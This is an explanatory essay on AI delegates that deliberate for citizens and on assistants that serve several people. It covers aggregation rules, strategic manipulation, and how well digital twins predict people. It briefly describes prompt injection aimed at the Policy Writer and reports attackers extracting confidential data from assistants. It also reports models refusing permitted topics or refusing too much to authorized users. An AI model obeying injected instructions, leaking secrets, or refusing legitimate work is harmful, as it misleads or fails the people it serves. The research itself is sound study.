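Even with the Habermas Machine, people have to write an opinion and a criticism for every question they want a say in. In 2018 the researcher César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which every citizen could have a digital twin to do this work for them. The twin, a software model of that person, would take part in far more decisions than anyone has time for. Anthis and colleagues, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tested a version of this in November 2026. Their AI delegates argue with one another, and a separate AI writes the group's policy.

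### From an interview to a budget

1. A delegate asks the person three questions about the topic.
2. Five delegates hold a text discussion under aliases. Each sends one message per round.
3. After every round a separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafts or revises a policy. Its last draft is the group's decision.

In the first experiments, language models also played the people. Groups of five had to agree on rules for AI swarms, which are teams of AI agents that work with little human direction. The Policy Writer could let a discussion run for up to 20 rounds, but it ended all 1,000 discussions after round five, the earliest point allowed. In 90% of cases, a simulated person's favourite rule was in their group's policy. A policy could contain ten rules, so there was room for every member's favourite. The simulated people also wanted much the same things, since 69% found their favourite rule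 in the policy of a group they had not belonged to.

The researchers therefore switched to fixed budgets, which the delegates had to divide among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, these were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, using less data, and giving people ownership of their data. Each simulated person stated an ideal budget $b$ before the discussion, and the researchers compared it with the group's final budget $g$:

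$$\text{similarity}=100-\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{4}|b_j-g_j|.$$

If someone wants to split the money 60, 20, 10 and 10, and the group decides on 30, 30, 10 and 30, the differences add up to 60 and the similarity is 70.

A high similarity can mean that the person already agreed with the others. In one run of the experiment, people's ideal budgets had an average similarity of 75.0 with their own group's decision and 68.8 with the decisions of other groups on the same topic. Having a delegate in the discussion therefore raised the similarity by about 6.2 points.

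### What gives a delegate influence

The researchers started 6,000 budget discussions and analysed 5,947, because models refused to discuss biological research in the other 53. They randomly varied each delegate's instructions, place in the speaking order and underlying model. Delegates had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated the person's preferred percentages or spoke later. Whether they argued analytically or appealed to emotion made no significant difference. Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or Mistral Large, and those on Mistral Large had the least.

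The effect sizes below come from a second run of 6,000 discussions, in which every delegate ran on one of Google's Gemini models.

| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Cooperativeness of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| Stating the person's percentages instead of no numbers | 2.5 |
| Exaggerating the percentages instead of stating no numbers | 2.1 |
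| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

The first two rows assume that every extra word and every step on the scale has the same effect. Each gain is small, but people gain only 6.2 points from having a delegate at all. If the effects add together, the best combination of length, cooperativeness, honest numbers and speaking order beats the worst by nearly 11 points.

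### What participants thought

In a preregistered study, 746 US adults tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on different topics. In the direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people. In the delegate version, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated in their place. In the third version, a single AI called the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and worked out a budget without a debate.

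Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for the direct discussion, 6.9 for delegates and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and the direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the questionnaire that participants completed after each process. The effect sizes for the study's other two measures of satisfaction imply lower figures, about 58% when participants compared all three processes at the end and about 40% for their ratings during the discussions.

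Each group contained only one real person, so the study can't show what people lose when delegates replace a conversation with other humans. Participants were evenly split when asked to imagine choosing between delegates and such a conversation. They generally thought their delegate had represented them accurately, and the preference for direct discussion can't be explained by the participants who thought otherwise. One participant felt they had "no agency", and another felt their agent was "steamrolled". Four in five were at least moderately worried about people manipulating such a process.

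### A rule that nobody wrote down

The Policy Writer turns what five delegates say into one budget, so it works as an aggregation rule. It is prompted to write a policy that "reflects what the representatives said" and to revise it to take better account of their opinions. The prompt doesn't specify whether to use the average, the median or the majority's favourite, so the choice depends on the model's training and might differ with another model. The influence experiment still reveals some of the rule's properties, because the researchers changed the inputs and measured the effect on the budget.

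A rule is anonymous, meaning it treats voters equally, if the result stays the same when they swap ballots. Speaking order violates anonymity because a person gets a result closer to their wishes if their delegate speaks last. The researchers drew the order by lot, which gives everyone the same chance of speaking last, but whoever does still has an advantage in that discussion.

The choice of model also violates it. This would matter most if people could bring their own delegates, because some could afford better ones. Low and colleagues already allow outside agents on Habermolt, their public website for AI delegates.

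Longer messages also counted for more, even though the researchers assigned lengths at random, so length was not a sign of stronger or better-informed views. This effect is more debatable, because a longer message is arguably a different ballot, and outside the experiment someone who has more to say may care more or know more.

The evidence on resistance to strategic behavior is mixed. Some delegates had instructions to wait for the first draft and then demand more than the person wanted. If the person wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the delegate would ask for 100%. Exaggerating worked better than giving no numbers. Honest numbers worked better than exaggerated ones in the main experiment and about as well in the Gemini run. The Policy Writer apparently discounts extreme demands, although its prompt doesn't mention them.

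This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the procedure is strategyproof. The researchers tested only one crude form of exaggeration, and a milder one might work. People can also gain without lying about their ideal budget, by telling their delegate not to compromise when they would be willing to. If everyone did this, the advantages would probably cancel out, and the discussions would just be longer and less friendly.

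Someone could also hide instructions to the Policy Writer in a message, an attack known as prompt injection. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, using opinions from a British deliberation experiment. He found that reasoning makes models more resistant.

### What a vote at the end would repair

Suppose that each delegate submitted a budget after the discussion and a published formula combined them. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, studied such formulas for voters who want the result to be as similar as possible to their own ideal, by the same measure that Anthis and colleagues use. Take three people with these ideal budgets:

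| | Consent | Surveillance limits | Less data | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Person 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Average | 33.3 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Median | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

With the average, person 1 can again gain by exaggerating. If she claims to want everything spent on consent, the similarity between the result and her true ideal rises from 70 to 80. Taking medians, as in the bluntness example, doesn't work either, because the medians add up to only 60%.

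Freeman and colleagues solve this by adding "phantom" votes, one more than the number of people, and raising them until the medians add up to 100%. In their independent markets mechanism, the phantoms are evenly spaced from zero upwards. For these three people, the phantoms end up at 0, 30, 60 and 90 for every priority. The medians of the seven votes are 30, 30, 10 and 30. Person 1's false claim no longer changes the result. The researchers proved that nobody can gain by misreporting under a rule of this type. The mechanism is also proportional. If six people want all the money spent on one priority, three on another and one on a third, the split is 60, 30 and 10.

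The mechanism sometimes picks a budget even though another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Freeman and colleagues proved that no proportional rule of this type can avoid this problem. The protection against lying depends on how people compare budgets. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) points out that it fails for more general preferences, such as those of a person who cares more about one priority than the others.

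With a vote like this, the speaking order, the length of the messages and the choice of model would no longer affect how much a ballot counts. Nobody could hide an instruction in a number either. But all of these could still affect what the delegates put on their ballots, because a stubborn delegate may have persuaded the others. The organizers could instead count the budgets that people chose before the discussion, but then the discussion wouldn't affect the result. People could also read the discussion and vote themselves, but that would take some of the time that delegates are meant to save.

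Habermolt uses a formal voting rule, the Schulze method, but this is not enough to ensure that the result reflects its users' own views. Its delegates' opinions tend to converge. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within a discussion on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.745 when delegates relied on their general notes about their users and 0.649 when they had interviewed those users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Users can correct their delegates at any time, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion, so the vote mostly counts ballots that users neither wrote nor corrected.

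### How well models predict individual votes

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) consider a delegate to represent someone well if the group reaches the decision it would have reached with that person present. This test is sensible for a group of five, but almost any delegate would pass it in a large electorate, because one vote rarely changes the result. Thousands of delegates with the same bias could each pass and still reverse the decision together. It therefore matters how often models mispredict people and whether the errors go in the same direction.

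An early test used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, covering 8,719 choices that 267 people made between pairs of policy proposals. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) trained six language models on half the participants and used them to predict the others' choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models were usually more accurate than the assumption that people always choose their own side's proposals. But Gudiño-Rosero reports that all six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without.

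Newer studies give the model much more information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In the current version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts their answers to a general social survey.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
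| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews clearly helped, and much of the remaining error comes from people's own inconsistency. But neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of how people behaved in games with real money, and those games may be closer to bargaining over a budget.

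Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had less success with twins based on people's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, covering topics from hiring algorithms to misinformation, the twins were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for models given only demographic details and 62.9% for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20. The twins were also more accurate for people who were educated, well paid or politically moderate. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the remaining questions and the interview both dealt with people's lives and social attitudes. The difference between the studies' results may mean that twins work best on subjects close to what the person has already discussed.

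An accurate model can still misrepresent a group. Suppose a model mispredicts the votes of 15 out of 100 men, wrongly assigning 12 to the Republican and three to the Democrat. It is 85% accurate, but it puts the Democratic share among men 9 points too low. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) reports errors of this kind when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model were used to predict votes in three US presidential elections. Both models predicted about 85% of votes correctly for 2020. But in all three elections, Claude put the Democratic share among men 8.5 to 10.6 points too low and the share among women too high, so its predicted gender gap was about three times the real one.

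A vote cancels out random errors but not systematic ones like these. Asking Claude five times didn't help, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent racial groups made things worse, and its error for Native Americans, a group of only 89 people, rose from 12 to 26 points. Leaving gender out of the voter's description cut Claude's largest gender error by 42% without significantly reducing accuracy. Leaving out race increased the errors, because the model then missed real differences between groups.

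Simulated respondents can match the totals for each survey question but not the combinations of views that real people hold. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared people's complete sets of survey answers with those of simulated respondents. In their main tests, all six language models covered the real combinations less well than a program that drew each answer separately from the real totals. This matters for rules that give groups seats in proportion to their size, because those rules depend on which views the same people hold.

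Delegates may still be better than nothing for people who would otherwise not take part. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting in which delegates learned how people voted and replaced them when they were absent. The results were close to those with full turnout, and minorities got their way more often. In practice, how well this works depends largely on who is absent. People with less education tend to vote less often, and they were also among the people the Brazilian and American twins predicted least accurately.

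## One assistant serving several people at once

A household robot or an assistant in an office's group chat serves several people directly, whereas an AI delegate speaks for one person and a separate procedure combines the group's wishes. When the people sharing an assistant want different things, whatever it does favours some of them over others.

### A weighted sum of everyone's utilities

Economists often answer this problem by adding up utilities. A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a group should add up its members' utilities, and supported this with a theorem. It has three conditions:

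- Each person chooses between gambles by their average utility.
- The group, or an agent acting for it, does the same with a utility function of its own, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
- The group respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one gamble, so does the group, and if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

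$$W=w_1U_1+w_2U_2+\dots+w_nU_n,$$

apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

The group is indifferent whenever all its members are, so its utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes, and so is the group's. Therefore, when one list of utilities is halfway between two others, the formula for the group's utility must give it a value halfway between theirs. The same reasoning applies to lotteries with other odds, and only a weighted sum plus a constant meets the requirement for all of them.

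The theorem has been controversial ever since. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites decades of discussion about its ethical meaning and whether it allows for a fair distribution. Peter Diamond's 1967 objection concerns fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the only ticket to a concert, and their weights and utilities are equal. Giving Alice the ticket then has the same value as tossing a coin for it, so the assistant has no reason to toss the coin, though most people would think it does.

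The theorem also does not specify the weights. If we double all of Bob's utilities, the new numbers describe the same choices, but he counts twice as much in the sum. "Equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how a unit of Bob's utility compares with a unit of Alice's, and their choices between gambles cannot settle that.

### Weights that follow successful predictions

People who share an assistant may also disagree about what will happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch asked what two people with different beliefs should want from a machine that acts for both. Critch and Russell presented the result again with a simple example in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017).

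Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

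A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. Critch proved that every such policy maximizes a weighted sum of what the two people expect, provided that the robot may choose between policies at random. When the robot observes something, $o$, the part of the sum that its later actions can still affect is

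$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[U_A\mid o]+w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[U_B\mid o].$$

$P_A(o)$ is the probability that Alice gave to the observation beforehand, and $E_A[U_A\mid o]$ is the utility she expects after it. The robot must therefore multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200. If both people have the same beliefs, their weights always change by the same factor, so the ratio stays constant, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

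A small disagreement may not change the outcome. If Alice had given red a 60% chance and Bob 40%, the weights would be 3 to 2 after the cake turned out to be red, and the robot would still split it. In this example, one person gets the whole cake only if the weights differ by more than 2 to 1.

### Would people accept shifting weights?

Critch calls the result "a little counterintuitive" because the robot gives more weight to the wishes of whoever predicted better, as well as trusting that person's forecasts. He defends this by arguing that both people want it when they agree on the policy. If they insist on fixed weights, they give up something they both value.

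However, the bet looks good to both only because they disagree. Whatever the colour, the robot now produces a total utility of 30 instead of 40. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect each person to get 15 instead of 20. Theorists call agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs "spurious unanimity", and many doubt that a group should respect it. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) notes that respecting unanimity can lead to unacceptable conclusions when people are uncertain about the world. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that, under two unanimity conditions, society can respect everyone's preferences only if everyone shares a single set of probabilities. The robot in the cake example judges Alice's prospects by her beliefs and Bob's by his, so it does not have to form a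 shared view.

The effect also grows over time. Suppose that each day Alice gives some event a 60% chance and Bob gives it 50%, and that such events happen 60% of the time. If their weights start equal, Alice's is typically about 7.5 times Bob's after 100 days and more than 1,500 times Bob's after a year. Bob was only slightly worse at forecasting, perhaps about matters that neither of them cares about, but the robot now gives him almost no weight. He accepted this risk because he expected his own forecasts to do better.

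A person who has lost most of their influence also has a reason to leave. Critch and Russell acknowledge this by saying that the approach could help people negotiate contracts, provided they still uphold the contract after the bets are settled. They are mainly concerned with two countries that might share a very powerful AI system instead of racing to build one each. The bets would make sharing more attractive at first, but a country that lost a bet might try to take back control of the system.

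Critch lists other gaps. A robot that serves only Alice is also Pareto-optimal, so the two people still have to negotiate the starting weights. Each will compare the deal with what they could get alone. The theorem also assumes they know each other's beliefs and have decided not to change their own. But Bob may know something Alice doesn't, and she might give up some of her weight to learn it. People could also lie about their beliefs, much as participants in multi-principal assistance games could gain by acting misleadingly.

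People accept bets in insurance and business contracts, where they can see what they are betting on. They would probably object to a robot that treated everything it observed as a bet. Critch and Russell suggest that making the bets explicit could produce contracts that appeal more to both sides. A designer could do this by changing the weights only to settle bets that the owners have specifically agreed to.

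### Comparing policies by rank

Shifting weights still require a common unit to start from. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid this requirement by using ranks. They consider an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that everyone describes the same way but in which each person rewards different things. A program can often infer a person's rewards from their behaviour, but not the scale of those rewards.

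The researchers therefore measure how good a policy is for a person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. Because there are infinitely many policies, they represent each one as a point whose coordinates are the proportions of time that the agent spends taking each action in each situation. The points fill a solid shape with flat sides. A flat cut through a policy's point separates the policies that a person likes less from those she likes more, and the policy's rank for her is the share of the volume on the worse side of the cut. A policy's Borda count is then the sum of its ranks over all the people.

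This picture also gives a guarantee for everyone at once. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of such a shape leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume, about 37%, on each side. The policy at the centre of gravity is therefore better than at least 37% of all policies for every person, however many people there are. Alamdari and colleagues proved that no higher share can be guaranteed in general. This share is low, since a random policy beats half of the others on average for any one person, but a random policy might be among the worst for somebody.

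The centre of gravity also doesn't depend on what people want. The researchers' algorithm instead searches for the highest rank that a single policy can give everyone. It tries a rank, checks whether any policy gives everyone at least that rank, and then tries a higher or lower one. The check is quick once the program has estimated the volumes. Plurality, one of the easiest rules to apply to a short list of options, is much harder here. Finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is the favourite of reasonably close to that many people.

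Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Each person cares about certain warehouses and loses something whenever one of them has an incident. The researchers drew the sizes of these losses at random, so some people's rewards were on a much larger scale than others'. They then rescaled each person's results to run from the worst policy for that person to the best, and measured how unequal the rescaled results were.

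| Rule | Inequality among five people with one warehouse each (Gini index, 0 is equal) | Inequality among ten people with random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 44 | 20 |
| Best result for whoever is worst off | 29 | 21 |
| Borda count by volume | 2 | 10 |
| Highest rank that everyone can have | 2 | 6 |

The rule that maximized the total almost ignored one person. The researchers assume that the scales are arbitrary, which would make this a serious fault. If the scales reflected real stakes, however, it might have been right to neglect someone who had little to lose. The measure of inequality cannot distinguish between these cases, because the rescaling removes any difference in stakes before the comparison.

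Ranks also depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose a robot can play Alice's music or Bob's. If it divides its time evenly, each of them likes the result better than half of all policies. If the designer instead lists two versions of Bob's music that sound the same to both people, more of the possible policies play a lot of Bob's music. An even division then ranks above 75% of policies for Alice but only 25% for Bob. To make the ranks equal again, the robot has to cut Alice's music to 29% of the time. This is another case of the near-copies problem, and the designer has to decide which actions count as different before the ranks are very meaningful.

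### Who chooses the rule?

Most current assistants have no formula for combining people's wishes. Users describe what each person wants, and a language model recommends something. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what three models do when two reasonable rules give different answers. The rules come from research on group recommendation, which deals with choosing things like films and restaurants for several people. One picks the option with the highest sum of ratings, and the other, like max-min training, picks the option whose lowest rating is highest. One of the test cases had these ratings:

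| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Choosing the highest sum gives the third option, and choosing the highest minimum gives the fourth. The study used 2,000 sets of ratings, half random and half taken from people's ratings of films. The two rules gave different results in 1,200 sets. The study gave every set to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus under each of three kinds of instruction, which produced 18,000 responses.

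When the request didn't mention how to combine the preferences, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of the conflicts and rarely asked which rule the users wanted. When the request said that the model should not decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, the models recommended an option in only one of 3,600 conflicts. They almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. When the request let the model choose a reasonable approach, all three models always recommended an option, but often different ones. In the example, GPT and Qwen picked the third option and Claude picked the fourth.

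The table shows how often each model's recommendation matched the highest sum. Nearly all the others matched the highest minimum.

| Model | Random ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, model may choose | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, model may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

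When Du told the models which rule to use, they were right in all 1,500 trials, so errors in arithmetic don't explain these differences. The models also don't have fixed rules of their own, since repeating the same request changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Two people who rely on such an assistant are using an aggregation rule that they can't see and that may differ the next time they ask.

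When users kept the choice, the instructions explicitly told the models to consult the user if different approaches led to different options, which makes the models' restraint less impressive. But when both people had the same favourite, the models usually still recommended it under those instructions. GPT did so every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 83%.

Asking the user may also be unfair to the other person. In the example, the user gets 1 point from the highest sum and 4 from the highest minimum, and the model's question shows which option each rule selects. A user who wants the fourth option can therefore say they prefer the highest minimum. A fairer assistant would ask both people, ideally before either knew which option each rule selects. Du's study covers only single exchanges about numerical ratings for two people, so it doesn't show how models handle longer negotiations.

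### Following rules about whose instructions count

Organizations often decide in advance whose instructions take priority. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 26 models can follow such rules. They point out that models are trained on conversations with a single "user" role. The chat interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different people, so they put everyone's requests under that one role and labeled each with a name.

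In the first test, simulated employees with authority levels from 1 to 10 gave instructions that sometimes conflicted. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to development of a new model while an engineer asked to continue. The assistant had to select the valid instructions and then carry them out. In the second test, it could reveal confidential information, such as salaries, only to certain people, while others tried to get it through pressure or false claims of authorization. In the third, it had to find a meeting time by asking participants when they were free. The scores below are out of 100.

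| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Helping authorized users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1 | 54.6 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 58.9 |

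Nearly every model was worse at carrying out instructions when users' instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 with compatible instructions to 86.8 with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62. The models had applied Du's two rules perfectly to ten numbers, but applying a priority rule to written requests from several people is evidently harder.

To test whether models infer authority from job titles, the researchers also gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title and explained that authority followed responsibility for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, while three other models showed no clear change.

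Protecting secrets often conflicted with being helpful. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything to the wrong person, but it failed to help many people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so testing it with a single question would have overstated its safety.

Having several people in a conversation did not always cause the leaks. In a follow-up with four older models, Yang and colleagues removed everyone except the person being tested. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker, but in none when authorized users were also present. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell three times as far over the conversation when others were present. All four models were more helpful to authorized users who were alone, perhaps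 because attackers in the same conversation made the models refuse too much.

For scheduling meetings, by contrast, keeping track of several people was a large part of the difficulty. The same four models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often when one organizer answered for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints. Some failures with several people happened because the model announced a time before hearing from everyone.

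Language models also played the people in these tests, and a weaker simulator reduced success at arranging meetings by 3 to 28 points, so the rankings are more informative than the absolute scores. The tests also leave out the harder part of aggregation, which is setting the priorities, because Yang and colleagues fixed those themselves. They warn that an assistant that simply obeys seniority could reinforce existing inequalities of power, and they want real assistants to use explicit rules that people can inspect and contest to decide who has authority.

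### People affected by someone else's assistant

An assistant that works for one person can affect many others. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found 118 cases of risk that arose when an assistant designed for one user involved other people. In most cases, these people used the assistant or communicated with it, but in some they did neither.

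An assistant can also involve people who do not use it. With access to a user's email, calendar and documents, it can combine scattered details about a friend and infer something sensitive that no single message reveals. A wearable assistant may record people nearby, and a voice assistant may mistake a bystander's remark for part of its user's request.

An assistant can also cause problems for the people who receive its messages. An assistant that gathers information for one employee may send so many requests to colleagues that it disrupts their work. In one case, someone impersonated a user and got an agent to spread false claims about another person.

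The studies tested a remedy for 32 of the 118 cases, only proposed one for another 70, and offered none for the remaining 16. The review covers what researchers chose to study, so these numbers don't show how common each problem is. Chen and colleagues also found no method shown to reliably turn several people's preferences into a feasible and fair plan. In a test of group travel planning, for example, assistants missed some people's preferences, broke the group's constraints and served some members better than others.

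Bystanders raise the question that Baum calls standing, which is whose preferences a rule should count. Including bystanders in a weighted sum might not protect them, because small gains to ten users from a recording could outweigh a large loss to one bystander. A fixed limit would often suit the bystander better. Yang and colleagues use such limits for confidential information, which their assistant must not reveal to an unauthorized person, however useful that would be to others.

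The protections that researchers have tested for bystanders mostly limit what an assistant captures. Some filter out voices other than the owner's, and one crops other people and objects out of camera images before uploading them. Other protections would let bystanders see that an assistant is recording, find out how long it keeps the data, or opt out, but these are still mostly proposals.
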